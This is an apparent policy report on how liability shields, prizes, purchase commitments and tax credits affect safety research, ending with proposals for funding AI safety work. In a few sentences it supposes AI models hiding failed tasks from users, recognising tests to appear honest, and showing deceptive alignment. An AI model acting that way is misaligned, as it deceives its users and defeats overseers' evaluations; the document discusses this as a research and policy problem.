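Congress has passed several liability shields to keep companies in a market, including the 1998 law that lets suppliers of implant materials out of lawsuits early. The shields differ in what replaces ordinary lawsuits. People harmed by childhood vaccines or nuclear accidents have another source of compensation. Sellers of anti-terrorism products get protection once the government has evaluated the product. Several states protect companies from data-breach lawsuits if they follow a recognised security standard, with no government check beforehand. Congress also set a time limit on most lawsuits against manufacturers of small aircraft.

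A shield removes some of the savings from preventing harm, but it may also keep companies working on a product they would otherwise abandon.

### Vaccines: a fund that compensates the injured

A surge of lawsuits over side effects drove many makers of childhood vaccines out of the market in the early 1980s. Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) warned that both existing and promising new vaccines could become unavailable, even though almost all medical authorities thought the benefits of vaccination far outweighed the harm.

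In 1986 Congress created a compensation programme for people injured by vaccines against polio, whooping cough, diphtheria, tetanus, measles, mumps and rubella. A tax on the vaccines funds it, and injured people don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. Finkelstein (2004) explains in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* that successful claims pay considerably less than the average court award. Vaccine companies don't have to do any safety research in return.

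The tax doesn't reward safer designs either. It is now 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against, however safe the vaccine is. Suppose a company sells ten million doses a year of a vaccine against one disease, and those doses cause ten injuries costing $500,000 each. If the company were liable, a design that halved the injuries would save it $2.5 million a year. Under the programme, the tax is $7.5 million a year with either design. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the law also bars lawsuits claiming that a company should have designed a safer vaccine. Two dissenting justices objected that this left nobody to ensure that manufacturers kept improving their designs.

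Finkelstein tested how research was affected by the shield and two other policies that guaranteed demand, or seemed to. In 1991 the government recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare began to cover flu vaccination in full. Finkelstein used up to 26 other diseases as controls. Together, the three policies added 1.2 to 1.3 new clinical trials a year for each affected disease, about 2.5 times the average of 0.5 before 1987.

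That estimate combines the shield with the demand policies. Finkelstein's yearly counts allow a rough calculation for each vaccine:

| Vaccine | Policy | Trials per year before | Trials per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pertussis | Liability shield | 0.50 | 2.85 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | Liability shield | 0.25 | 2.08 |
| Polio | Liability shield | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | Liability shield | 0.25 | 0.23 |
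| Hepatitis B | Recommended for all infants | 0.78 | 2.88 |
| Flu | Covered by Medicare | 0.36 | 2.50 |

Trials for the unaffected diseases rose by about 0.3 to 0.4 a year over the same periods. Trials therefore clearly increased after both demand policies, but after the shield they clearly increased only for pertussis and for diphtheria and tetanus. Those two increases partly reflect the same trials, because Finkelstein counts a combination vaccine once for each group of diseases it covers, and pertussis vaccines usually protect against diphtheria and tetanus too.

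Companies also had the most room to improve the pertussis vaccine. Finkelstein notes that very good vaccines already existed for three of the four shielded groups. The old pertussis vaccine had caused many of the lawsuits, and in the 1990s American companies replaced it with one that had fewer side effects, even though the shield had reduced their liability. But Japan had used vaccines of the new type since 1981, so the shield may have helped bring a safer product to the American market without leading anyone to invent it.

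Finkelstein's other results fit that explanation. Trials increased within about a year of each policy, at first almost entirely at companies that already sold vaccines, which suggests these companies revived shelved projects. Finkelstein found no clear increase in patents or animal testing, even after allowing for delays of up to ten years. Vaccine makers patent relatively little of their basic research, so the patent result is weak evidence on its own. Still, the study gives no reason to expect a shield to increase early-stage research.

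Drug regulation may explain why the shield didn't make vaccines obviously less safe. A company has to test a new vaccine and get FDA approval before selling it, whether or not anyone can sue. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* argues that reducing liability can make society better off when a regulator already checks safety, but can make it worse off without one.

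### Nuclear power: insurance and a shared pool

In the 1950s, insurers would cover only a small part of the potential damage from a severe reactor accident, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped their liability and promised government money beyond what private insurance would pay. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a pool funded by the industry.

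Reactor owners now carry about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. In return for the cap on their liability, companies give up some legal defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The coverage also protects designers and suppliers, who therefore have little reason to fear lawsuits from the public.

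The pool gives owners a stake in one another's safety but weakens each owner's responsibility for its own accidents. Suppose an accident causes $5.2 billion of harm to the public. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners of 94 reactors split the remaining $4.7 billion, or $50 million per reactor. If the accident happened at a company's only reactor, that company would pay $50 million, about 1 percent of the harm. A company with ten reactors elsewhere would pay $500 million.

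Price-Anderson doesn't protect an owner from losing its reactor. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million for claims by the public and related legal costs, while cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion. An owner has good reason to pay to prevent an accident like that even without lawsuits. This incentive is too small when an accident would harm the public much more than the owner.

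Insurers and industry bodies also press nuclear operators to run their plants safely. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. A mutual insurer owned by the power companies partly bases its premiums for plant damage on those grades, so a poorly run plant costs more to insure. Trout lists such pricing among the ways insurers can reduce harm, along with monitoring customers, refusing coverage and funding safety research. Trout also argues that insurance is most effective as regulation when the law directs liability to one party, as Price-Anderson does in practice.

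Emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the decade after the institute opened, but this before-and-after comparison can't show that the institute caused the decline. Federal regulators tightened their rules at the same time, and operators had just seen an accident destroy a reactor. The industry had been under Price-Anderson's liability shield for 22 years before it created the institute, so the accident probably did more than the shield to prompt its creation.

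### Small aircraft: a time limit on lawsuits

American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001). They blamed the decline on lawsuits, which could involve any aircraft they had ever built, including models from the 1930s. The industry's spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) reports that preparing documents for lawsuits sometimes took 20 percent of engineers' time.

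The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most lawsuits against the manufacturer over accidents that happen more than 18 years after an aircraft's first delivery. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that aren't flying scheduled services. A replacement part starts its own 18-year period. Victims who weren't on board can still sue, and so can people hurt because a manufacturer knowingly hid required safety information from the aviation regulator. Apart from not hiding that information, manufacturers don't have to do anything in return for the protection.

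The time limit mostly removes liability that can no longer influence design. If a new aircraft would cost its maker $5,000 a year in expected damages for 40 years, those damages have a present value of about $48,900 at a discount rate of 10 percent. The Act removes liability for the last 22 years, which account for only $7,900, or 16 percent, of that value, so the manufacturer keeps most of its incentive to make the new aircraft safer. It also has less reason to worry that a better design will become evidence against the old ones, because most of the aircraft already flying were over 18 years old when the Act passed.

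Aircraft shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000. The manufacturers' association reported that research spending had risen by more than 150 percent, and Cessna, which had stopped making small piston-engine aircraft in 1986, started again. These before-and-after comparisons can't separate the Act's effect from that of a booming economy. The experts GAO consulted rated the Act as the most important cause of the recovery in manufacturing, but they also credited economic growth and new arrangements for sharing business jets. After inflation, the average piston aircraft cost 25 percent more in 1999 than in 1994.

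Lawsuits may also have been a smaller cause of the original collapse than manufacturers said. Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022) notes that shipments began falling sharply in 1980, several years before insurance costs jumped. Sales of boats and recreational vehicles collapsed at about the same time, and cheap used aircraft were plentiful. If lawsuits had been the main problem, the Act should have led to a fuller recovery, but manufacturers shipped only 1,782 piston aircraft in 2025 (General Aviation News, 2026), compared with roughly 14,000 in 1978.

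### New aircraft designs and accidents

The best-known new design was the Cirrus SR20, which came with a parachute for the whole aircraft. FlightGlobal's *Cirrus, with its SR20, sets the style for revitalisation* contrasts it with Cessna's plan to restart production of updated older models. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, established manufacturers had held back partly because they feared new safety features would lead to more lawsuits over their old aircraft. Shay's *One Aircraft Category Dominates General Aviation Aircraft Deliveries* reports that Cirrus delivered 797 aircraft in 2025, more than Cessna's parent company.

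But the Act gave Cirrus little direct help. The company had no large fleet of old aircraft to protect, and it would remain liable until 2017 for an SR20 delivered in 1999. The Act could have helped indirectly by making insurers and investors more confident about the industry. But AOPA says insurance costs became steadier without falling much, so it's hard to credit the Act with Cirrus's parachute.

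The evidence on accidents is better. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) compared aircraft over and under 18 years old before and after the Act, allowing for each aircraft's model, age and year of manufacture. Once owners could no longer sue the manufacturer, the yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11 percent. The effect disappeared when Helland and Tabarrok reran the analysis as if the law had passed in an earlier year. Tabarrok's post about the published version, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), gives a figure of 13.6 percent and attributes the drop partly to modest decreases in flying.

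Aircraft owners seem to have become more careful when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. Helland and Tabarrok found that owners retired old aircraft sooner and flew them much less at night. Pilots have a lot of control over the risk, since GAO attributes more than two-thirds of accidents to pilot error. The study shows that a shield can make users more careful, but it doesn't show that a shield leads manufacturers to do more safety research, because it deliberately compares aircraft whose design was already fixed.

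Heavy liability may also have made flying more dangerous by keeping old aircraft in use. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) estimates that an ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. The paper attributes a 90 percent fall in sales of new aircraft to liability costs. If recession and cheap used aircraft caused much of that fall, the estimate overstates the harm from liability.

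Flying's *Manufacturer Mandates* reports that the liability that remains gives manufacturers a strong reason to require pilot training and maintenance for their aircraft. These requirements are a useful precaution, but they aren't research into safer designs.

### Anti-terrorism products: approval after an evaluation

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies feared ruinous lawsuits if a security product failed to stop an attack. The SAFETY Act of 2002 was meant to keep that fear from discouraging useful products, as *The Office of SAFETY Act Implementation* explains. The US Department of Homeland Security, which published that document, runs the programme.

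A company applies for one of two levels of protection. The lower level, designation, limits the company's liability to an agreed amount of insurance and rules out punitive damages, according to SecurityInfoWatch. A version of designation covers products still in testing. The higher level, certification, adds a legal defence that can defeat a claim entirely.

To qualify, a company must provide evidence that its product works. Under the US Code, DHS must consider any feasible scientific studies of how well the product reduces the risk of harm. IDA, a research organisation that helps to evaluate applications, says the process should take 120 business days. Preparing an application can take much longer. One security company told SecurityInfoWatch's *Tech Trends* that certification took two years but set it apart from its competitors.

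DHS approved 67 products and services in 2007 and 65 in 2008, for a total of 240 by the end of 2008, according to FCW's *DHS approved 65 technologies under Safety Act* (2009). These approvals show that companies wanted the liability protection, but they don't show that the law led to inventions, because existing products and ordinary services also qualify. DHS's *Approved Technologies* list includes, for example, unarmed guards who screen people and vehicles at airports. The Heritage Foundation's *Expand the SAFETY Act to Make the U.S. More Secure* calls the programme a success and recommends that it explicitly cover cybersecurity. Showing that the programme caused new research would require a comparison with similar products that couldn't qualify.

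DHS approval gives a company a reason to test its product but less reason to improve it afterward. Like a judgment-proof company, an approved seller saves nothing by preventing harm above its liability limit, and its insurer keeps any savings below that limit unless the seller's premium falls. Customers may still pay for a better product. Approvals also expire, which gives DHS a chance to ask for something better. The airport guards' approval, for example, lasted five years.

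### Data security: a defence for following a standard

Many companies spend too little on protecting the personal data they hold from theft. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 addresses this by giving a company a defence against certain lawsuits over a data breach if it had a written security programme that reasonably followed a recognised standard, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut's law of the same year protects companies only from punitive damages, as does a 2025 Texas law for small businesses.

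These laws don't require anyone to test the company's defences before it qualifies. The company must have a written programme and follow it, but a court considers whether it did so only after a breach and a lawsuit. The company's records will then be important evidence, so it may spend money on documents that would persuade a judge, even if spending it on defences would do more to stop an attack.

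The defence can encourage companies to adopt a standard while giving them little reason to go beyond it. Suppose a company has a 5 percent chance of a breach that would cost it $10 million in damages. The defence is worth up to $500,000, so the company would spend $200,000 to meet the standard. If another $100,000 of security research would cut the chance of a breach from 5 to 3 percent, it would save the company $200,000 in expected damages without the defence, but nothing if the defence were completely reliable.

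The company would still bear its own losses from a breach, such as lost customers and days offline. Ohio's defence also doesn't cover claims for breach of contract. When a standard changes, companies in Ohio have a year to catch up, so research by others can raise the level of security a company needs to qualify for the defence.

The spread of these laws to other states doesn't show that they improve security. Comparing companies in Ohio with similar companies elsewhere would give better evidence than counting breaches before and after 2018, because attacks became more common everywhere. Even then, reported breaches would be hard to interpret, because a company that improves its monitoring may discover breaches it would once have missed and so report more of them even as its security improves.

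### What each shield leaves in place

The shields ask different things of companies and leave them with different reasons to do further safety research:

| Shield | What the company must do | Who checks | Remaining reasons for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine programme | Pay a tax on each dose | FDA, before sale | Winning sales from less safe vaccines |
| Price-Anderson Act | Buy insurance and join the pool | Insurers and regulators, continuously | Losing a reactor, higher premiums |
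| Aircraft time limit | Not hide safety information | A court, after an accident | Liability for the first 18 years |
| SAFETY Act | Show that the product works | DHS, before approval | Customers, renewal, liability up to the cap |
| State data-breach laws | Follow a recognised standard | A court, after a breach | The company's own losses, revised standards |

The aircraft law leaves the most liability on new designs. This works only if harm appears while the product is fairly new. If a design flaw took 20 years to cause an accident, the manufacturer would not be liable for the accident and would have little financial reason to look for the flaw.

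When another payer replaces liability, how it charges companies matters as much as whether it pays victims. A flat tax gives a vaccine maker no financial reward for reducing injuries. An insurer that can tell a well-run reactor from a poorly run one can charge the safer owner less. The vaccine programme could do the same by lowering the tax on vaccines that cause fewer injuries. This would be fairly easy for a common side effect, but for a very rare one, millions of doses might be needed to tell which vaccine was safer.

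A liability shield that depends on product testing works best when the test measures the relevant danger. DHS can test whether a scanner finds hidden explosives, but it can't stage a real attack by people who have studied the scanner's weaknesses. A standard that describes good procedures is easier to apply when nobody can test the result directly, but a company can follow every procedure and still have an unsafe product. In both cases, a company gets no extra protection for fixing a danger that the test or standard doesn't cover.

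## Prizes, purchase commitments and tax credits

Governments and donors can also pay for safety research directly. Exclusivity is worth only what customers will pay for the protected product, and a liability shield is worth only what the company would otherwise have lost in court. Direct payments don't have these limits, so they can support research that protects people who never buy the product. But the payer has to define what the money is for, and the definition depends on the kind of payment.

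| Payment | What the payer must specify in advance | When the company gets the money | Who pays for failed research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | A test of success | After passing the test | The entrant |
| Purchase commitment | A product standard, a price and a quantity | As it delivers the product | The company |
| Tax credit | A definition of eligible spending | After spending on research, successful or not | The company and taxpayers |

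Suppose a research project costs $800,000 and has a 10 percent chance of success. A $10 million prize makes the project worth trying, because the expected reward is $1 million, and nine times out of ten the sponsor pays nothing. A 25 percent tax credit costs the government $200,000 whether or not the project succeeds, and the company goes ahead only if it expects at least $600,000 from other sources. The credit's advantage is that nobody has to describe a successful result beforehand.

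### A century of prizes for farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England held competitions for farm machinery at its annual shows. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) uses records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939. The society usually announced its prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the entries. They measured the force needed to pull each plough and tried out reapers on a working farm during the harvest. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough. A year later they gave it to an improved version of one of the rejected machines.

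Doubling the prize money for a type of machine was associated with about 7 percent more entries, and each additional medal with 12 percent more. Brunt and colleagues also counted patents, because inventors might have entered machines they would have built anyway. Between 1856 and 1872, the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed schedule, so the timing of a field's prizes had little to do with how quickly it was already advancing.

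In those years, doubling the prize money raised the number of patents by less than 1 percent, while an additional medal raised it by 8 percent. An additional medal raised the number of patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, a sign that the invention was valuable, by 18 percent, though this estimate is less certain after accounting for prize money. Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect on patents over the whole century, so the evidence that prizes led to inventions comes mainly from these 17 years.

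Medals probably mattered because winners could advertise them. The prize money averaged about a third of the price of a winning machine, so doubling it added little. The results therefore show that prestige can attract inventors, but not how they would respond to a prize large enough to cover the cost of research.

Brunt and colleagues also checked whether the prizes merely drew inventors away from other farm machinery, and found that inventors were no more likely to switch fields when the prizes favoured a different one. Patenting rose even among inventors who never entered the competitions, perhaps because they learned from the prizes which machines farmers needed.

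Inventors could still have changed the timing of their work. Suppose they would normally patent 30 ploughs a year. If they held back four in each of the two years without plough prizes and patented them in the prize year, the annual counts would be 26, 26 and 38. The prize year would have 46 percent more patents than either of the other years, but the three-year total would still be 90. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such delays.

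Prizes may also fail to attract the most valuable inventions. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of the Royal Society of Arts from 1750 to 1850, found that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually chose patents over the society's prizes. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, whereas the agricultural society let inventors have both a patent and a prize. Losing inventors to patents is less of a problem for safety methods that no customer would pay for, since their inventors give up little by entering a contest.

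### One large prize or several smaller ones

Sponsors also have to decide how to divide the prize money. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, compared two ways of doing this in a software contest in Mexico. They gave 184 people, working alone or in teams, 54 hours to design software that would help small clinics and laboratories get access to medical equipment. They randomly assigned some entrants to compete for a single $15,000 prize and the others to compete for ten prizes, ranging from $6,000 to $600 and also totaling $15,000.

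About a third of entrants in each group submitted a project. Judges ranked the projects in the single-prize group about 23 percent higher for novelty, but not significantly higher overall. A single prize makes a safe, ordinary idea less attractive, because only the winner earns anything. Most entrants, including the winner of the single prize, said they would have preferred several prizes.

The random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the farm-machinery records, but the contest drew only 42 submissions and lasted only a weekend. Someone who can risk a weekend may not be able to risk two years on a research project with a small chance of winning, so several prizes or some money in advance could work better for long projects.

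### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Once a vaccine company has paid for research and a factory, buyers can press it to charge little more than the cost of making each dose. A company that expects this may build a small factory or never develop the vaccine. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains how donors can reduce this risk with a purchase commitment, in which they agree in advance to add to the price.

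In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that then killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. From 2009, companies could sign ten-year contracts to supply a suitable vaccine for at most $3.50 a dose, plus a subsidy on the first doses. The programme divided the subsidy in proportion to how much each company promised to supply, so one that promised 30 million of the 200 million doses needed each year would receive 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. If the programme had instead paid a bonus for each dose, a company with no competitors could have built a small factory and collected the whole fund slowly.

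Critics say the commitment did little for research because the donors chose a disease that already had a vaccine. The MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that poor countries lacked it because of its price. Evaluations for Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran the programme, largely agree. The first found that two suitable vaccines were already at an advanced stage when the donors chose the disease. The final one found no evidence that the commitment sped up work on new vaccines, though it did encourage companies to develop multi-dose vials, which made supply cheaper.

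The Serum Institute of India brought out a new qualifying vaccine in 2019, but it had also received substantial direct funding. Nobody knows whether it would have developed the vaccine without the purchase commitment.

The evidence that the commitment expanded supply is stronger. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with a rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought without such a commitment. In the countries Gavi supports, coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised. This is only one comparison, and Kremer, Levin and Snyder helped design the programme. However, Gavi's final evaluation also credits the commitment with increasing supply.

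The programme was therefore a weak test of whether a purchase commitment can cause research. Kremer and colleagues think commitments for more distant products could do more good, but they expect politics to favour products that are nearly ready. Companies with such products have more reason to lobby, and politicians want results while still in office.

Arbel suggests using government purchasing for AI safety and gives Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines, as a model. The government promised Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses before regulators had approved its vaccine. But the pandemic had already created enormous demand, so it is hard to tell how much the promise added to Pfizer's incentive.

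Arbel's own proposal is much looser, giving AI companies that showed leadership in safety priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and government data for safety research. The government wouldn't commit to a price or quantity, so a company couldn't calculate whether a project would be profitable. A true purchase commitment might promise $50 million for licences to a system that withstands three months of attempts by a team of hired attackers to steal a model's weights. Such a standard is much harder to write for a model that would never deceive its users.

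### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The contest focused on securing ordinary software, which includes much of the software AI companies rely on. Each of the seven teams that reached the final received $2 million (DARPA, 2024). The top three then won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

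The organisers could score the final automatically because they had planted flaws in real programs. To prove it had found a flaw, a system submitted an input that made the program fail, for example by crashing. A repair earned more points, but it had to stop the failure without breaking the rest of the program. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, explain that the organisers tested each repair against the inputs all the teams had found, so a team couldn't score by blocking only its own input.

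The finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent, and repaired 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 percent. The finalists also discovered 18 flaws that nobody had planted and repaired 11 of them, all in Java programs, according to CyberScoop.

The contest measured reliability as well as ability. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard testing tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Given an input that triggered each flaw, an off-the-shelf coding agent repaired 33. The winning team built much of its lead while some of its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, so they had no obvious reason to play down the team's technical achievement.

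Automatic scoring also has limits, because a repair can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore had people check the repairs from their own tests, which took two person-weeks for one set of experiments. A security contest can show that a particular attack no longer works, but not that every attack will fail.

All seven finalists released their systems as open source. DARPA also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the systems, and Theori, which placed third, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators. A sponsor that wants adoption may have to pay for it separately, because a prize for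 invention doesn't pay anyone to use the result.

The contest produced useful tools, but it had no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could also find serious software flaws by 2026, although Cybersecurity Dive reports that the contest's systems are much cheaper to run.

The contest provides even less evidence about how to redirect the leading AI companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for using their models, but the competitors were mainly universities and security companies. The $4 million first prize would pay for about an hour of Anthropic's computing at its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026. A prize of that size can attract a small company or a university team, but it would barely affect how a leading AI company assigns its chips.

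### Prizes for alignment research

Prizes for alignment have been much smaller. In late 2017, the first round of the AI Alignment Prize attracted more than 40 entries. The organisers, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, awarded a total of $15,000 to six winners (*Announcement*).

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to make a model's answers accurately reflect the information it has learned. It received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and gave another 24 proposals $1,000 each. These awards totaled $274,000.

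The organisers judged proposals by looking for counterexamples, cases where a method would still produce a model that gives false answers. In the discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one participant posted two rough ideas that the organisers thought existing counterexamples already covered, and asked them to explain why. Looking for counterexamples is a reasonable way to judge early ideas, but judges may fail to think of one even when a method is flawed. The contest attracted ideas but didn't solve the problem, and the centre later described another open problem as central to its approach.

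Security prizes are easier to judge because an attack either works or doesn't, and anyone with the same software can repeat it. Some alignment prizes could share this advantage if they rewarded people for finding failures. For example, a sponsor could offer $100,000 for a repeatable case in which a particular model hides a failed task from its user. A prize for making the model honest would be much harder to judge, because a model that answers 10,000 test questions honestly may have learned to recognise tests.

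Better tests are therefore worth funding in their own right. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition offered $250,000 for new ways to measure AI risks and awarded three first prizes of $50,000 each. The judges still had to decide whether each test measured safety or mostly general capability.

*AI safety prizes*, a proposal aimed at donors who have made money from AI, suggests much larger prizes with clear criteria and independent judges. It argues that donors whose investments are growing quickly should prefer to pay later, and that advanced AI could by then help with the judging. Waiting has these advantages for donors, but researchers need salaries and computing power in the meantime, so the proposal suggests combining prizes with upfront funding.

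Britain's AI Security Institute funds alignment research through grants. In 2026 its Alignment Project awarded £27 million to 60 projects from more than 800 applications (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). The average grant of £450,000 was larger than the Alignment Research Center's entire prize fund. Grants let researchers start without their own money, and the institute only has to choose promising projects, which is easier than defining what counts as a solution. But the institute pays even if the research fails.

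Prestige could also be part of the reward. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, provided they publish some of their safety methods. Arbel notes that workplaces in a US safety recognition programme have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages. But the programme admits only workplaces with good safety records, so much of that difference may have existed before they joined. The farm-machinery medals are better evidence, although farmers could see for themselves whether a plough worked.

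### Tax credits for safety research

A tax credit could encourage safety research at the leading AI companies without requiring the research to succeed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25 percent credit for safety research, broadly defined. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on this research than the year before, publish its findings with sensitive details removed, and maintain a public policy for managing AI risks. The advocacy group recommends that the credit expire after ten years, which would give Congress a reason to review it.

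The details of the formula matter a great deal. Haykel, who explains the proposal for the group, imagines a company with $40 million of eligible spending and calculates 25 percent of the full amount. Haykel then treats the resulting $10 million as income exempt from tax, which is worth much less than $10 million off the tax bill. Suppose the company spent $30 million the year before and pays tax at the federal rate of 21 percent. The proposal could then mean three different things:

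| Rule | Calculation | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Credit on all eligible spending | 25% × $40 million | $10 million |
| Credit on the increase only | 25% × ($40 million − $30 million) | $2.5 million |
| Tax exemption, as in Haykel's example | 21% × 25% × $40 million | $2.1 million |

The first rule pays mostly for research the company was already doing. If it raised its spending from $30 million to $30.1 million, it would receive over $7.5 million for $100,000 of additional research. If its spending stayed at $30 million, it would receive nothing.

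A credit on the increase avoids this, but this year's spending becomes the baseline for next year's credit. Suppose the company plans to spend $50 million next year. Another $1 million of research this year would add $250,000 to this year's credit and take $250,000 off next year's. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the company gains only about $23,000, an effective subsidy of about 2 percent.

The government could instead measure every increase from one fixed year. The company would then keep the full 25 percent, but the credit would also pay for growth that would have happened anyway. If its safety spending was going to rise from $30 million to $120 million along with the rest of its research, the company would collect $22.5 million without changing its plans. A baseline that grew with the company's total research spending would work better, because it would reward only an increase in the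 share devoted to safety.

Even a full 25 percent credit may not move scarce chips out of capability research. A block of chips might be worth $15 million to a company for capability research, while using it for safety research would count as $10 million of new eligible spending. The resulting $2.5 million credit would change the company's decision only if it already valued the safety research at $12.5 million or more. A company making a loss would get no immediate benefit from an ordinary credit, since it owes no income tax. Haykel suggests paying such companies in cash or letting them sell their credits.

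Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), propose a wider plan that combines a credit for safety research with tax incentives for customers who buy safer AI products. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and use the money for public safety research. Their model is the orphan-drug credit, which Arbel says worked by changing where rich drug companies spent their next dollar.

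Arbel suggests that customers could receive a tax credit of perhaps 10 percent on certified AI services. This would make safety worth paying for even when customers don't notice it, but it would require the kind of test that a research credit avoids. Arbel's suggested criteria include resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The reward would also grow with sales, like the paediatric extension for drugs, so it would favour large companies.

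### Relabelled research and the audit reply

The main objection to a research credit is that companies could claim it for work that mostly improves capabilities. Suppose a company spends $30 million on research it calls safety and $20 million on training its models to follow instructions. The next year it does the same work but reports all of it as safety research. Its reported safety spending rises from $30 million to $50 million, so a 25 percent credit on the increase would pay it $5 million for no additional research.

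Arbel calls the concern real and says the tax plan addresses it with formal attestations and audits. An earlier draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), proposes that companies keep detailed records of their safety work and that the US tax agency, the IRS, draw on its experience with the ordinary research credit. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, reports that the plan would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, such as testing models against attacks, and refine them later. Narotzki also warns that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI.

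Audits should work well against invented expenses and fairly well against sudden relabeling. In the example, an auditor could apply this year's definition to last year's accounts. Both years would then show $50 million, and the company would get nothing. The ordinary US research credit already requires companies to treat expenses consistently from year to year.

A consistent definition doesn't help when new research serves both safety and commercial purposes. If the company spends another $20 million on training models to follow instructions, an auditor can confirm that the work is new and makes the models safer, but can't easily tell whether the company would have done it anyway to improve its product. A lower credit rate for dual-purpose work would be a reasonable compromise between excluding it and paying the full credit, since the company already has a commercial reason to pay for part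 of it.

Publication would let outsiders check the claims and let other companies use the results. But a company would have to reveal some of its methods to rivals in return for a quarter of what those methods cost to develop. It would probably accept those terms for a method of protecting customers' data that it already planned to publish, but refuse them for a training method that also gave it a lead in capabilities.

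## Exclusivity as a reward for AI safety work

A drug company that tests a medicine in children earns six more months of the exclusive rights it already holds. An AI company could earn something similar only if it held a right that expires while its product still sells. Most rights AI companies hold either have no end date or last far longer than the products they protect.

### What an AI company could have extended

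US law has no single right that covers a whole AI system. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that different rights protect different components. Companies also use contracts to forbid customers from training competing models on a model's answers.

| Right | What it protects | How long it lasts | What an extension would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Methods and systems that qualify | 20 years from filing | Years after the method is obsolete |
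| Copyright | Code and other material that people wrote | Usually 95 years for a company's work | Nothing of value |
| Trade secret | Weights, training data, unpublished methods | Until the secret gets out | Nothing, because it has no fixed term |
| Contract | A model's answers, against customers who agreed to the terms | As long as the terms apply | Nothing, because it has no fixed term |

Leading AI companies replace their best models within months, so extra time at the end of a patent is worth almost nothing to them. Suppose a patented training method earns $100 million in its first year and its earnings halve every year after that. In its twenty-first year, the first that a longer patent would cover, it would earn about $95. The US patent office also usually takes about two years to grant a patent, and by then rivals may have moved on to another method.

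Companies also hold many AI patents only for defence, and a longer patent is a weak reward for a company that never planned to enforce it. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020) describes how large technology companies patented heavily while giving away much of their AI research. The companies wanted to be able to countersue if a competitor sued them, which a Google patent lawyer compared to mutually assured destruction. In 2014 Google, Amazon and Facebook urged the Supreme Court to make abstract software patents harder to get.

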